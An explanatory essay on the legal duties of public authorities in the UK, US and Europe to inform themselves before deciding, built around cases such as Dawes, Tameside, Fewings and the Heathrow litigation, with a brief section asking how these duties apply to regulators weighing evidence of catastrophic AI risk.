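# Legal duties of public decision-makers to inform themselves before acting

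## What it means for the law to require an informed decision

Public authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States and Europe have legal duties to inform themselves before they act. If a minister, a regulator or a local council makes a decision without finding out the facts it depends on, or without considering facts already on its files, a court can set the decision aside. Judges developed most of these duties in ordinary disputes over houses, schools, visas and licences, but the duties apply wherever officials hold legal powers. An English case about an empty house shows how they work.

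### The house on Wyatt Road

In 2003 Zoe Dawes acquired 133 Wyatt Road, in Sutton Coldfield, and the house next door as an investment. In 2015 neighbours complained to Birmingham City Council that number 133 had stood empty for many years. The council estimated that the city had 7,700 empty private homes, and it had a policy of buying such homes compulsorily as a last resort. In 2018 it made a compulsory purchase order for twelve properties, including both of Dawes's houses, and the Secretary of State confirmed the order in April 2019.

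The order gave the council the power to take the house, but to transfer ownership the council also had to execute a general vesting declaration. The council wrote to Dawes that it would execute the declaration at once unless she made the house habitable and arranged for someone to live in it, which implied that it would hold off if she did both.

Officers went inside on 7 August and again on 26 September 2019, when they thought progress was negligible. A third inspection, scheduled for 17 December, did not take place because Dawes's father, who was to meet the officers, had gone into hospital that afternoon. Nobody rearranged it, although Dawes had earlier suggested a date in January. In February she told the council by telephone that she had been carrying out works, and then the first Covid lockdown began.

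On 24 June 2020 the officers met and wrote down three options: take the house immediately, inspect it, or ask Dawes for documents showing that someone lived there. One officer favoured an inspection because she had passed the house in the daytime and seen a light on. A colleague replied that a light on during the day suggested an empty house. They decided to take it. Later that day an officer looked at the outside and noted lights, no scaffolding and a stack of paint by the patio doors. Nobody contacted Dawes, who by her own account moved in on 1 July. The council executed the declaration on 13 August, nearly eleven months after any officer had last been inside the house.

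In *Dawes, R (On the Application Of) v Birmingham City Council* (2021), the High Court of England and Wales quashed the declaration, depriving it of legal effect. Mr Justice Holgate held that no rational authority could have thought, on the material the council had, that it knew enough to take the house. He did not decide whether Dawes was living there. The council gave many pages of reasons for doubting it in witness statements, and asked the judge to refuse any remedy, arguing that a proper inquiry would very probably have led to the same result. He declined because the council had assembled that material after the event, and to weigh it he would have had to hear witnesses and find the facts himself, which he called "forbidden territory which belongs to the decision-maker".

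The judge limited the ruling by saying that it rested very much on unusual circumstances. Much of the case against the council came from its own files. In July 2019 it had told Dawes that an internal inspection was "essential", and in March 2020 its officers were still planning one. A council that had never treated an inspection as necessary would probably have been harder to fault.

### Judicial review, and the line between lawfulness and merits

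Dawes used judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, not whether it was right. An individual, a company or an organisation can bring a claim. The Administrative Court's *Admin Court Judicial Review Guide* (2025) describes the possible defendants as persons and bodies whose powers are governed by public law. These include government departments, regulators and local councils, as well as private bodies when they carry out public functions. If a civil servant in a department made the decision, the claimant sues the Secretary of State.

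"Decision" has a wide meaning here. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for civil servants, includes policies, guidance, reports, regulations, delay and failure to act. Acts of Parliament are the main exception, because UK courts cannot quash them.

Most judicial review claims never reach a full hearing. A claimant must first persuade a judge that the case is arguable. The Institute for Government, in its explainer *Judicial review*, counted 3,597 claims in 2018, of which 184 reached a full hearing. The public body won half of those and lost 40 per cent. Applications have risen recently. Local Government Lawyer, in *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026), reported 1,300 for that quarter, most often against local authorities (410) and the Home Office (400).

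The remedy is also narrower than many people expect. As the Government Legal Department explains, a court usually quashes the faulty decision and sends it back. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, on its page *Judicial review*, warns would-be claimants that the public body may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully. Birmingham could have gone back to Wyatt Road, inspected the house, found it derelict and taken it. Sending a decision back is sometimes pointless, but there is a constitutional reason for it. Parliament gave the choice to the council, so a judge who made it instead would be taking the council's power.

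A judge can find fault with an inquiry without ruling on the policy behind the decision. A court can use the council's own records to determine whether the officers had seen the inside of the house and, if not, whether they had any good reason for not looking. The judge's opinion has no legal weight on whether the city's need for housing justifies taking someone's property, because that is a question of policy.

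### The Wednesbury test and its counterparts abroad

The English test for how bad a decision must be before a court intervenes is named after *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The council in Wednesbury, in the English Midlands, had licensed a cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, with or without an adult. The owners argued that the condition was unreasonable, but the Court of Appeal ruled against them. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, pointed out that Parliament had set no limit on the conditions the council could impose and had provided no appeal. Honest people disagreed about whether children should go to the cinema on Sundays, and Parliament had not made judges the arbiters of that disagreement.

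Lord Greene did allow courts to intervene on two grounds. The first is that the authority ignored a matter it had to consider, or relied on one it had to disregard. The second is that its conclusion is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Lawyers now call such a decision Wednesbury unreasonable, or irrational. Lord Greene thought that proving this would take "something overwhelming". His example, borrowed from an earlier judge, was a teacher dismissed for having red hair.

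Hardly any public body makes a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable body could have made it, but judges apply this test, the Wednesbury standard, to the body's inquiry as well as to the result. The duty of sufficient inquiry, or Tameside duty, requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to get the information that the decision needs. It is named after a 1976 ruling of the House of Lords. In *Dawes*, where this duty was at issue, the judge asked whether any reasonable council could have thought that it knew enough about a long-empty house to take it, even though plenty of reasonable councils would take such a house.

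In *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce (2023) treat the inquiry duty as a form of Wednesbury review. They observe that although Wednesbury claims have a reputation for failing, claimants have used the duty routinely and with some success, in cases ranging from planning and homelessness to tax. They support this with a list of examples, which shows that such claims can succeed but not how often they do. They also stress that the duty's strictness varies with context.

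The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 directs American courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", a standard set out in the United States Code's *Scope of review* (2011). Courts have developed hard-look review from those words. In this form of review, best known from the Supreme Court's *State Farm* ruling of 1983, they check whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation for its choice.

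The EU courts review an EU institution's complex technical judgements for manifest errors of assessment, which means they look for plain mistakes and do not redo the science. They are stricter about how the institution prepared its decision, and check whether it had its facts right and examined every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially.

The European Convention on Human Rights is a separate treaty, with its own court in Strasbourg and a wider membership that still includes the United Kingdom. Article 2 protects the right to life. The Strasbourg court has interpreted it as also imposing positive obligations, which are duties on the state to protect people, in addition to its duty not to kill them. British judges apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for a public authority to breach a Convention right unless an Act of Parliament left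 it no choice.

These sources give rise to five duties, which differ in who owes them and in how much they demand.

| Duty | Who owes it | What sets it off | How strictly courts enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient inquiry (UK) | Ministers, regulators, councils and other public bodies | A decision that turns on information the body does not yet have | Lightly: a breach only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough |
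| Relevant considerations (UK) | The same bodies | A matter that statute makes mandatory, or one so obviously material that leaving it out would be irrational | Firmly for what statute requires, by the Wednesbury test for the rest; weight is for the decision-maker |
| Hard look (US) | Federal agencies | Agency action open to review, such as making or repealing a rule | Closely on data and reasoning, with deference on the choice of policy |
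| Careful and impartial examination (EU) | EU institutions and agencies | A decision that leaves the institution room for judgement | Closely on facts and procedure; manifest error only for complex technical judgements |
| Protection of life (European Convention, Article 2) | The states that have joined the Convention, through their public authorities | A real risk to life that the authorities know of or ought to know of | By asking whether the state did what it reasonably could; the choice of means is largely its own |

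### Gathering, considering and acting

In law, a minister's duty to take a risk into account is different from a duty to do something about it, although people often take the first to mean the second. A duty to find out about the risk is different from both. The distinction matters because a claimant who proves a breach of one duty may get nothing under the others.

*Dawes* concerned a failure to gather information. Both sides accepted in court that the condition and occupation of the house were obviously material. The officers had considered whether it was occupied, and had argued over what a light in a window meant. The council was at fault for considering these matters without information it could easily have obtained.

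The Government Legal Department describes a visa case, *R (Naidu) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016), in which officials failed to consider information they already had. The Home Office had refused a man a business visitor visa because his application contained a false document. He applied again with considerable new material. Officials relied on the earlier refusal to refuse him again and did not mention the new material. The court held this irrational. Further inquiry would not have corrected the error, because the Home Office already had the material.

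These duties mostly do not require an authority to act on the information it gathers. Once it has the information and has genuinely considered it, the authority decides how much weight to give each matter. According to the Government Legal Department's summary of a 2020 Supreme Court ruling about Heathrow Airport, a decision-maker may give a relevant matter no weight if doing so is rational. English courts occasionally find that a refusal to act was irrational. The Court of Appeal did so in 2020 in a case about Universal Credit, a social security benefit. The monthly calculation made some claimants' payments vary widely whenever a weekend or bank holiday shifted their payday, and ministers had refused to fix it. Lady Justice Rose described the problem as very specific and the case as one of the rare instances in which a claimant succeeds in proving irrationality.

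Anyone who wants a court to order action generally needs another legal basis. A statute may impose a duty to act, and American judges have an express power to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The other main possible basis is Article 2, the only one of the five duties in the table aimed directly at protecting people.

Still, a duty to gather information can matter a good deal to the outcome when the authority has already said how it will act on what it finds. Birmingham had made its decision about the house depend on whether it was habitable and whether Dawes was living in it. If an inspection had shown both, the council would have struggled to take the house without abandoning its own conditions. An authority that has made no such commitment can read an alarming report, record that it has done so and carry on as before.

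### The question for artificial intelligence

Courts have already applied such duties to the use of an AI system. South Wales Police used automated facial recognition in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet its equality duty, a statutory obligation to have due regard to discrimination. Tomlinson and colleagues read the ruling as requiring public bodies to take positive steps to identify and address the risk of algorithmic bias. The police were using the software themselves and could have had it tested for racial and gender bias.

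These duties are harder to apply to catastrophic risk, where the evidence consists of findings and expert judgements that bear on whether an activity could cause mass death or comparable, possibly irreversible, harm. Birmingham's officers could have settled their doubts by going inside the property, but no inspection will settle whether some future AI system would cause a catastrophe. The experts disagree, and private companies hold much of the relevant information. How far do the existing duties oblige an AI regulator or a minister to seek out that evidence, consider it properly once it arrives, and act on it if it is bad enough?

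## Which matters a decision-maker must take into account

Ministers have a legal duty to consider only some of the many facts that bear on a large decision, so a minister who ignores a report has not necessarily broken the law. English judges identify the facts that a minister must consider using a scheme that came from two disputes, one about stag hunting in Somerset and the other about an aluminium smelter in New Zealand.

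### Required, forbidden and optional matters

In August 1993 Somerset County Council banned the hunting of deer with hounds on a 148-acre strip it owned, which cut across land used by the Quantock Staghounds. Most of the councillors found hunting morally repugnant. Representatives of the hunt, among them William Fewings, challenged the ban, and the Court of Appeal held it unlawful by two judges to one (Magrath, 1995). A statute let the council acquire land for the "benefit, improvement or development" of its area, but nobody had drawn the councillors' attention to those words. Sir Thomas Bingham, who presided, accepted that cruelty to deer might have some bearing on the benefit of the area. But the councillors had never asked how a ban would benefit the area, and had debated as though they were private landowners who could forbid whatever they disliked.

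Lawyers now quote Lord Justice Simon Brown's dissent in *Fewings*, which divides the matters a decision-maker might consider into three categories. Mandatory considerations are those that Parliament requires the decision-maker to take into account, either by naming them in the statute or by implication. Other matters are ones that Parliament forbids the decision-maker to consider. The rest are optional, and the decision-maker may consider them or leave them out as he or she thinks right. No statute can list everything relevant to a decision, so the optional category is by far the largest.

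The same scheme had appeared fourteen years earlier in New Zealand. In April 1981 the government put a planned aluminium smelter at Aramoana, near Dunedin, on a statutory fast track (*Fast track for smelter*, Papers Past). The *National Development Act 1979* allowed ministers to do this for a major work that they considered likely to be in the national interest and essential for one of several listed purposes, such as self-sufficiency in energy. A coalition of objectors challenged the order, arguing among other things that ministers had left out relevant considerations.

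The coalition lost in *CREEDNZ Inc v The Governor General* (1981). Mr Justice Cooke explained that a court could strike down a decision for failure to consider a matter only if the statute, expressly or impliedly, obliged ministers to consider it. It was not enough that many people, "including the Court itself", would have considered it. He allowed an exception for matters "so obviously material" to a particular project that ministers must consider them directly even though the statute does not mention them. The House of Lords approved both passages in *In re Findlay* (1985), a case about parole policy, and they became part of English law.

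### How a statute implies a consideration

*Fewings* is an example of a successful argument from implication. The council lost because of a section that dealt with acquiring land and mentioned neither hunting nor the management of land. Lord Justice Swinton Thomas, who ruled against the council, thought the section fitted the case badly. Bingham reasoned that a council has only the powers the law gives it, and that the purposes for which it may acquire land are often the purposes for which it must use the land afterwards. A councillor voting on the ban therefore had to consider the benefit of the area.

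A similar argument failed in the litigation over a third runway at Heathrow Airport. In June 2018 the House of Commons voted by 415 to 119 for a national policy statement that favoured the runway, and the Transport Secretary formally adopted it. The statement set the policy for deciding a later application by the airport's owner, but did not itself authorise construction. Friends of the Earth and another campaign group, Plan B Earth, argued that the minister had failed to take account of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, which the United Kingdom had ratified in 2016.

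Part of their case rested on the Planning Act 2008, which required the minister to explain how the statement took account of "Government policy" on climate change. Plan B Earth argued that this policy included a commitment to the Paris temperature target, relying mainly on what two ministers had said in 2016. The Court of Appeal agreed that the minister had breached this duty, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales (2020), in *R (on the application of Friends of the Earth Ltd and others) v Heathrow Airport Ltd*, read "Government policy" as covering only established policy, and in 2018 the government was still working out its response to Paris. Ratifying a treaty binds the country towards other states, but it is not a statement of government policy under the Act.

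The government had also argued from implication. The Act expressly mentioned international obligations at the later stage, when a minister decides whether to allow construction, so the government said the Transport Secretary had to ignore them at the earlier one. The Divisional Court, the panel of the High Court that first heard the case, rejected this argument. When a statute does not mention a matter, the decision-maker is usually free to choose whether to consider it.

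### The Paris Agreement as an optional matter

The campaigners also relied on another section of the Planning Act, which obliged the minister to have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change. Parliament had not tied this duty to government policy. Climate change was therefore a mandatory consideration, as everyone agreed, but the parties disputed whether the minister also had to consider the Paris Agreement itself.

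To the extent that Parliament had not written the treaty into domestic law, decision-makers could generally choose whether to consider it. Lord Brown, the former Lord Justice Simon Brown, said in *Hurst* (2007) that officials exercising a discretion may usually take such a treaty into account but do not act unlawfully if they leave it out. In that case, a mother wanted a coroner to investigate whether the police had failed to protect her murdered son. Friends of the Earth therefore had to rely on the exception for matters so obviously material that a decision-maker must consider them.

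The Supreme Court confirmed that the test for the exception is Wednesbury irrationality. This gives decision-makers more room than Cooke's wording might suggest. He referred to the intention of the Act, and judges decide for themselves what an Act means. Under the Wednesbury test, they ask only whether the minister's view of what mattered was one a reasonable minister could hold.

Lord Hodge and Lord Sales then distinguished two ways in which an optional matter can play no part in a decision. If the decision-maker never thinks of it, the decision is lawful unless the matter was obviously material. If the decision-maker thinks about it but chooses to give it no weight, the court asks whether that choice was rational. They connected this to the wider principle that the decision-maker normally decides how much weight to give a matter, which Lord Hoffmann had set out in a 1995 planning case brought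 by Tesco.

Friends of the Earth argued that the minister had never exercised a choice, because officials had advised him that the law did not allow him to consider the Paris Agreement. The Court of Appeal accepted this and added that, if he had asked himself whether to consider the agreement, he could only reasonably have concluded that it was obviously material. The Supreme Court said the campaigners had confused a legal argument made by the minister's barrister with evidence of what the minister and his officials had actually done. The officials' evidence was that they had thought about the agreement and had followed advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, that the existing domestic carbon targets could be compatible with it. So the minister had taken the agreement into account, to the extent that those targets already covered it. The remaining question was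 whether he acted irrationally by not going further.

The judges thought the minister's view "plainly" rational, and noted that the barrister for Friends of the Earth barely argued otherwise. The minister could amend the policy statement if it turned out to conflict with the Paris Agreement, and whoever decided the later application would have to use the carbon targets in force at that time. The three main options for expansion, two at Heathrow and one at Gatwick, also had broadly similar emissions, so the Agreement was no reason to choose one over another. It could count only against building any of them, but the campaigners had not argued that the minister's belief in the need for a runway was irrational.

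The Supreme Court left open whether a minister could lawfully have forgotten about the Paris Agreement altogether, calling that question "not a straightforward issue". The case is therefore weaker authority on this point than its reputation suggests.

### Little-known and disputed risks

In the Heathrow judgment, the court also ruled that a decision-maker has no duty to work through every matter that might conceivably be relevant and positively decide to discount it. Without this rule, an objector could attack almost any decision by finding a fact that the minister's file did not mention. The rule also prevents someone worried about an obscure risk from winning just by showing that the risk was relevant and that the minister never thought about it.

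Suppose a minister licenses a new pesticide, and the only evidence that it could destroy a major crop is a paper in a minor journal. If the minister has never heard of the paper, the claimant has to show that no reasonable minister would have decided without it, which is hard to show when hardly anybody has read it. A law report in Estates Gazette adds the condition that the decision-maker knew of the matter or could reasonably have discovered or anticipated it. The courts have not been consistent about this. In a 1991 case brought by the Bath Society, the Court of Appeal first found a breach, then treated the minister's ignorance as relevant to whether it should quash the decision.

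If experts are publicly debating the risks of the pesticide, the minister can hardly claim not to know about them. A risk can be material even when experts disagree about it, and it could be serious enough that no reasonable minister would fail to consider it. But the disagreement makes it much easier to defend a decision to give the risk little or no weight. A minister who has read both sides and has rational grounds for accepting the less worried view has probably complied with this duty, even if most judges would have decided differently.

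In practice, a minister takes a greater legal risk by never considering an awkward matter than by considering and dismissing it, even though a court applies the same irrationality test to both. The government's position in the Heathrow case was strong because officials could show what they had considered and whose advice they had followed. If they had never thought about the Paris Agreement, the Supreme Court would have had to answer the question it left open.

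### *Keep Chiswell Green* and the "gamechanger"

In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered a case in which important new evidence appeared late and nobody asked the minister to read it. Developers wanted to build up to 391 homes on one site and 330 on another in the green belt near St Albans, where national policy allows such building only in "very special circumstances". The inspector at the public inquiry, which closed in May 2023, had a study from 2013 and 2014 that ranked the area as the most suitable in the district for release from the green belt. About five weeks after the inquiry closed, the local council published a replacement study by the engineering firm Arup, which concluded that releasing either site would harm the wider green belt.

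The council opposed both developments and had commissioned the Arup study, but did not send it to the minister. The residents' group, Keep Chiswell Green, knew about the study by September 2023 but did not send it either. One developer's consultant mentioned it in a letter, mainly to disparage the rival site and the council. In March 2024 the minister allowed both developments in a decision letter that did not expressly refer to the study. The residents then argued that he had been legally required to consider it.

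In *Keep Chiswell Green v Secretary of State for Housing* (2025), a High Court judge held that the claimants could not raise a point because they had not raised it with the minister. Lord Justice Lewis disagreed, because a minister can act irrationally by missing something that nobody has pointed out. He gave two examples. In the Bath Society's case, a minister allowed flats on a field but missed another inspector's earlier recommendation to keep it as open space, which his officials could easily have looked up. In *Cumberlege* (2018), a minister treated a local planning policy as out of date when he allowed houses in one Sussex village, although two months earlier he had accepted, in a decision about another village, that the same policy was up to date.

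The residents of Chiswell Green still lost. They argued that a minister must consider a matter if it is realistically capable of leading to a different decision, a formula that two High Court judges had used. Lewis rejected that test and wrote that the matter "must be a gamechanger". The Arup study did not qualify, mainly because it addressed a different question. It assessed which land the council might release through its next local plan, whereas the minister had to decide whether the need for housing outweighed the harm to the green belt. No independent examiner had yet tested the study, and the minister had already given that harm substantial weight. Lewis also counted the silence of the council and the residents against them. He said that if a party knows about new material and does not pass it on, that is likely to be a powerful indicator that the minister did not have to consider it.

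*A Gloss on the Friends of the Earth test* (2025), a post on the Administrative Court Blog, called the ruling an "arguable gloss" on the Supreme Court's test. *Post-inquiry material considerations in planning appeals* (LexisNexis, 2025) adopted the new word, describing an "irrationality 'game-changer' test". Taken literally, "gamechanger" would require a claimant to prove that the material would have changed the result, which is more than the Supreme Court requires. Lewis probably did not mean that, since he began from the Heathrow judgment and, when he turned to the facts, went back to asking whether it was irrational to leave the study out. The safer reading is that he was ruling out the lower threshold. Even that makes it harder to rely on a disputed report about a risk, because such a report might well change a minister's mind even if not every reasonable minister would have to consider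 it.

### Whether "obviously material" gives enough guidance

One complaint about this test is that nobody can tell in advance which matters are obviously material, and the judges' own disagreements support it. In the stag-hunting case, three judges classified the same moral argument in three ways. According to The Independent's *Law Report* of the first hearing, in 1994, Mr Justice Laws held that the law barred the council from considering it. On appeal, Bingham thought councillors could consider it if they related it to the benefit of the area. Simon Brown thought it necessarily relevant, so that a council that ignored it would have been open to criticism. The courts disagreed even more sharply over Heathrow. The Divisional Court thought the campaigners' argument too weak to deserve permission to proceed, but the Court of Appeal thought that no reasonable minister could have left out the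 Paris Agreement.

More precise wording is hard to find. American judges ask whether an agency ignored an "important aspect of the problem", but people can disagree just as easily about what is important. A fixed list of compulsory matters would be clearer, but judges who wrote one would be taking over a choice that Parliament left to ministers.

Decided cases give some of the guidance that the phrase lacks. In the Bath Society's case and in *Cumberlege*, the missing document dealt with the very point the minister was deciding, it contradicted his conclusion, and his own department either had it or had written it. The Arup study was less directly relevant to the decision. In the Heathrow case, a further decision was still to be made, and whoever made it would have to consider the climate evidence again. A planning lawyer can compare a new case with these and make a fair guess about whether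 the decision-maker had to take a matter into account.

When a risk is unfamiliar, a lawyer has much less to compare it with, because there may be no earlier ruling for the minister to contradict and no departmental file to overlook. The wording of the statute and the evidence people give the minister then matter a great deal. After *Keep Chiswell Green*, an expert who wants to make a risk hard for the minister to disregard should send the evidence before the decision and explain how it bears on the question the minister has to answer.

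## How much a UK minister must find out: the Tameside duty

A minister who has received no evidence on a matter may still have a legal duty to look for some. The duty is named after Tameside, a borough east of Manchester, where the government and a newly elected council fought over 240 school places in 1976.

### The grammar schools of Tameside

Tameside had five grammar schools, which chose their pupils by ability, and sixteen secondary moderns for most of the other children. In March 1975 its Labour council proposed to make all secondary education comprehensive, with no selection by ability. Three of the grammar schools would become comprehensives, and the other two, Ashton and Hyde, would become sixth-form colleges. Fred Mulley, the Education Secretary, approved the plan that November, but this did not oblige the council to carry it out. Opposition to the plan was central to the Conservative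 campaign in the local elections of May 1976, as Richardson (2026) recounts in *The 1976 Tameside power shift that changed UK public law forever*, and the Conservatives won.

The new council wrote to Mulley on 7 June to say that it would keep the grammar schools for the time being. It would also honour the places its predecessors had already allocated to about 3,000 children, unless their parents asked for a change. Keeping Ashton and Hyde as grammar schools created 240 places for eleven-year-olds, which the council would fill using school reports, records and interviews. The parents of 783 children applied for them.

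On 11 June Mulley ordered the council to go back to the old plan. The Education Act 1944 let him do this if he was "satisfied" that a council was proposing to act unreasonably. Both sides accepted that "unreasonably" meant in a way that no reasonable council would act, so Mulley's preference for comprehensive schools was not enough. The council did not comply, and he asked the courts to enforce his order. He won in the Divisional Court and lost in the Court of Appeal. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, heard the case over three days at the end of July, with the new school term a month away. It ruled for the council on 2 August and gave its reasons in October.

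Wilberforce (1976), in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC*, held that the word "satisfied" left the judgement to the minister only up to a point. If a minister's judgement depends on facts, a court must check that the facts exist and that the minister took them into account, even though evaluating them is for the minister alone. Mulley's department had relied on the teaching appointments, building contracts and course preparations already made under the old plan, but Wilberforce called these points "completely exploded". Lord Diplock thought it likely that the minister "had been inadequately informed of the facts".

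The remaining issue was the selection of pupils for the 240 places. There was time to do it properly if the primary schools' head teachers helped, but three teachers' unions had threatened to withhold their members' cooperation, and only three of the 49 heads had agreed to hand over their reports and records. In Lord Diplock's view, Mulley therefore had to consider whether the heads would go on refusing once they knew he would not stop the council. If some would, he had to consider whether the selection would then be so unreliable that no sensible council would attempt it. Nothing in his letter to the council or in his officials' evidence showed he had thought about either point.

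Lord Diplock's test, which lawyers still quote, is whether the minister asked himself the right question and took "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it correctly. The question comes first because it determines which information is relevant. Mulley lost because he had asked himself the wrong question. The case that gave the duty its name therefore contains little about how much inquiry is enough, and later judges had to work that out.

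In Parliament that December, an MP accused the judges of getting facts wrong themselves (Hansard, 1976). The MP said Wilberforce was wrong to date the approval of all the proposals to November 1975, because an earlier minister had approved a substantial number of the schools as far back as 1969. Another of the MP's complaints was that facts one of the Law Lords had expected officials to know were "total figments of the noble Lord's imagination". Whether or not the criticism was fair, a court that checks a minister's facts in a three-day hearing can also get them wrong, which is one reason to leave most of the inquiry to officials.

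### Six principles from a royal reburial

In 2012 archaeologists found the skeleton of Richard III beneath a car park in Leicester. The Justice Secretary had given the University of Leicester a licence to exhume him, and the university planned to rebury him in the city's cathedral. The Plantagenet Alliance, which according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014) represented a group of collateral descendants, argued in court that the minister could not be properly informed about where to rebury the king unless he first consulted the public and the king's relatives, or appointed a panel of experts.

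Lawyers remember the High Court's decision in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014) for its list of six principles on the duty of inquiry, although the claim failed. The same principles appear in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Balajigari and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), a group of test cases about migrants whose declared earnings did not match their tax returns.

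An authority must take reasonable steps to inform itself, but it does not have to find out everything that might bear on the decision.

The authority, not the court, decides how to inquire and how thoroughly, unless its choice is irrational in the *Wednesbury* sense. This rule comes from *Khatun*, a 2004 case against Newham council in London. Lord Diplock's phrase "reasonable steps" could have meant steps that a judge considers reasonable, but *Khatun* settled that it means steps that a reasonable authority could consider sufficient, which gives officials much more discretion.

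A court should therefore not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The *Dawes* test is whether any reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough.

Before applying the test, the court has to establish what material the authority had. An authority that keeps no record of its inquiries risks a finding that it made none. In a 2022 case against Lambeth council, which Tomlinson and colleagues summarise, the council had placed a homeless family outside the borough. It could produce no evidence that it had looked into how a change of school would affect the children, so the court inferred that it had not.

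The duty exists to make the decision rational, not to ensure fairness to the person affected. In practice, it may require a minister to ask outside bodies with specialist knowledge. This differs from a duty to consult the public, which the High Court said arises only from a statute, a promise, an established practice or, exceptionally, where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Someone worried about a risk to the whole population can therefore complain that the minister lacked information, without having been treated unfairly themselves, but usually cannot complain that the minister did not consult the public.

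The last principle, that a wider discretion makes it more important for the minister to have all the relevant material, is in tension with the others. Judges usually respond to a wide discretion by intervening less. The test for a breach stays the same, though, so this principle works mainly as an argument about what a reasonable minister would have wanted to know.

The list as a whole favours the government, but ministers sometimes lose. Tomlinson and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which the Business and Energy Secretary refused consent for a large electricity project and suggested connecting it at a different substation. The minister had not found out whether the alternative was feasible, and the court held that a project of such public interest needed a more thorough investigation. In 2018 the Lord Chancellor lost a case about emergency legal help for people facing the loss of their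 homes. The Lord Chancellor had enlarged the area each contract covered, on the theory that bigger contracts would be more sustainable, but the evidence for this consisted of assumption, conjecture and anecdote. Although no statute required a finding about sustainability, the Lord Chancellor had chosen it as the reason for the change and so needed enough information about it to decide lawfully.

### Information that emerges after the decision

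A court judges the inquiry by what the authority knew, or should have known, when it decided. In *Tameside*, Wilberforce looked at the position on 11 June 1976, the date of Mulley's order, and said that the judges were "not entitled to see what happened thereafter". Tomlinson and colleagues, citing the 1981 case *Powis*, state the modern rule that the duty does not extend to information that comes to light after the decision, unless the decision-maker should have known it at the time.

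*Tameside* also shows how the exception works. In July 1976, weeks after the order, experienced teachers swore statements for the council. One said that a panel of twenty could choose the 240 children in a week. Another said that Barnet, in north London, used to select 850 pupils from about 3,000 in ten working days. The practices they described went back to the 1960s, and Lord Salmon found it "incredible" that the department had not known about them. So if a laboratory discovers that a chemical is dangerous a year after a minister licenses it, the discovery does not make the licence unlawful. But if the results were already in print when the minister signed, and officials in that field would normally have read them, a court might treat the minister as having known about them.

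The rule suits decisions that an authority takes once, such as granting a licence. An authority must keep justifying some other decisions, such as holding someone in immigration detention, so new information bears on whether it may continue. The most important recent ruling on when officials must make further inquiries came from an immigration detention case.

### Warning signs

*AH&IS -v- SSHD* (Jefford, 2025) concerned two men whom the Home Office had detained at Brook House, an immigration removal centre. Both had been in immigration detention before, had shown serious mental health problems there, and had won release and compensation after going to court. The Home Office then detained them again, IS for five and a half months from July 2023 and AH for just over three months from December 2023.

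Home Office policy presumes against detention, and the presumption is stronger for vulnerable people. Officials should use the most up-to-date information and keep assessing the risk while a person is detained. Separate rules require a doctor to report if detention is likely to harm a detainee's health or if the doctor suspects the detainee has suicidal intentions. The Home Office should then reconsider the detention. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee describes failures in the treatment of two detainees, AH and IS. AH told staff that he had recently harmed himself and had previously received mental health treatment in custody, but staff did not find the records. He harmed himself again in 2024, and no new report followed. The Home Office conceded that it had detained IS unlawfully. It defended its treatment of AH by arguing that isolated or minor incidents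 from years earlier had little or no bearing on his current state.

Mrs Justice Jefford did not accept this. She held that officials need more than a "series of snapshots without context and background" when a detainee's mental health is in issue. In AH's case, she found, they should have considered his earlier diagnoses and asked whether anything had changed. She added that the Home Office has a duty to seek further information at least when something happens that gives it grounds to review whether detention is proper.

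Eleven years earlier, in *DK*, Mr Justice Haddon-Cave had required less of officials. He held that the "mere possibility" that a detainee might be mentally ill did not oblige them to make "a full trawl" of the medical records and obtain a full psychiatric assessment. An inquiry had to be reasonable, proportionate and tailored to the case. The two rulings are consistent. Officials do not have to search for signs of illness when they have seen none in particular, but they have a concrete reason to look at a man's history if they have seen him harm himself and their department has previously paid him compensation over his detention.

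It is less clear how far the 2025 ruling applies beyond detention. Jefford described the required inquiry as "specific to the particular policy", and that policy expressly requires current information. Kumar-Banerjee thinks the fuller duty is limited to mental health, and at one point limits it further, to people in the highest of the policy's three risk levels. That second limit seems too narrow, because officials had placed AH himself in the middle level. The formal orders do not settle the matter either. The declarations Jefford made about the failings in the system at Brook House, set out in *AH v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Jefford, 2026), rest on the human right not to suffer inhuman or degrading treatment.

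Other cases follow the same pattern without any such policy. In 2018 the High Court ruled against officials who had concluded that a man was not a victim of trafficking. The officer who arrested him in March 2016 had noted signs of trafficking, but a police email that September was inconsistent with the officer's account. Tomlinson and colleagues report that the court held that this conflict should have shown the officials that they needed more information, and that they should have suspended the investigation if the man's absence prevented them from getting it. A warning sign of this kind is a specific item on the authority's own file that casts doubt on its intended conclusion, and general unease about a subject would probably not be enough.

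### The equality duty as a stricter form of inquiry

Parliament has imposed a more demanding duty of inquiry for equality. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The section covers race, sex, disability and six other characteristics. In 2012 Lord Justice Elias explained that an authority must be properly informed before it can have due regard to these needs. An authority that lacks the relevant material must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the people affected. The courts have added that the duty continues after the decision and that an authority cannot delegate it.

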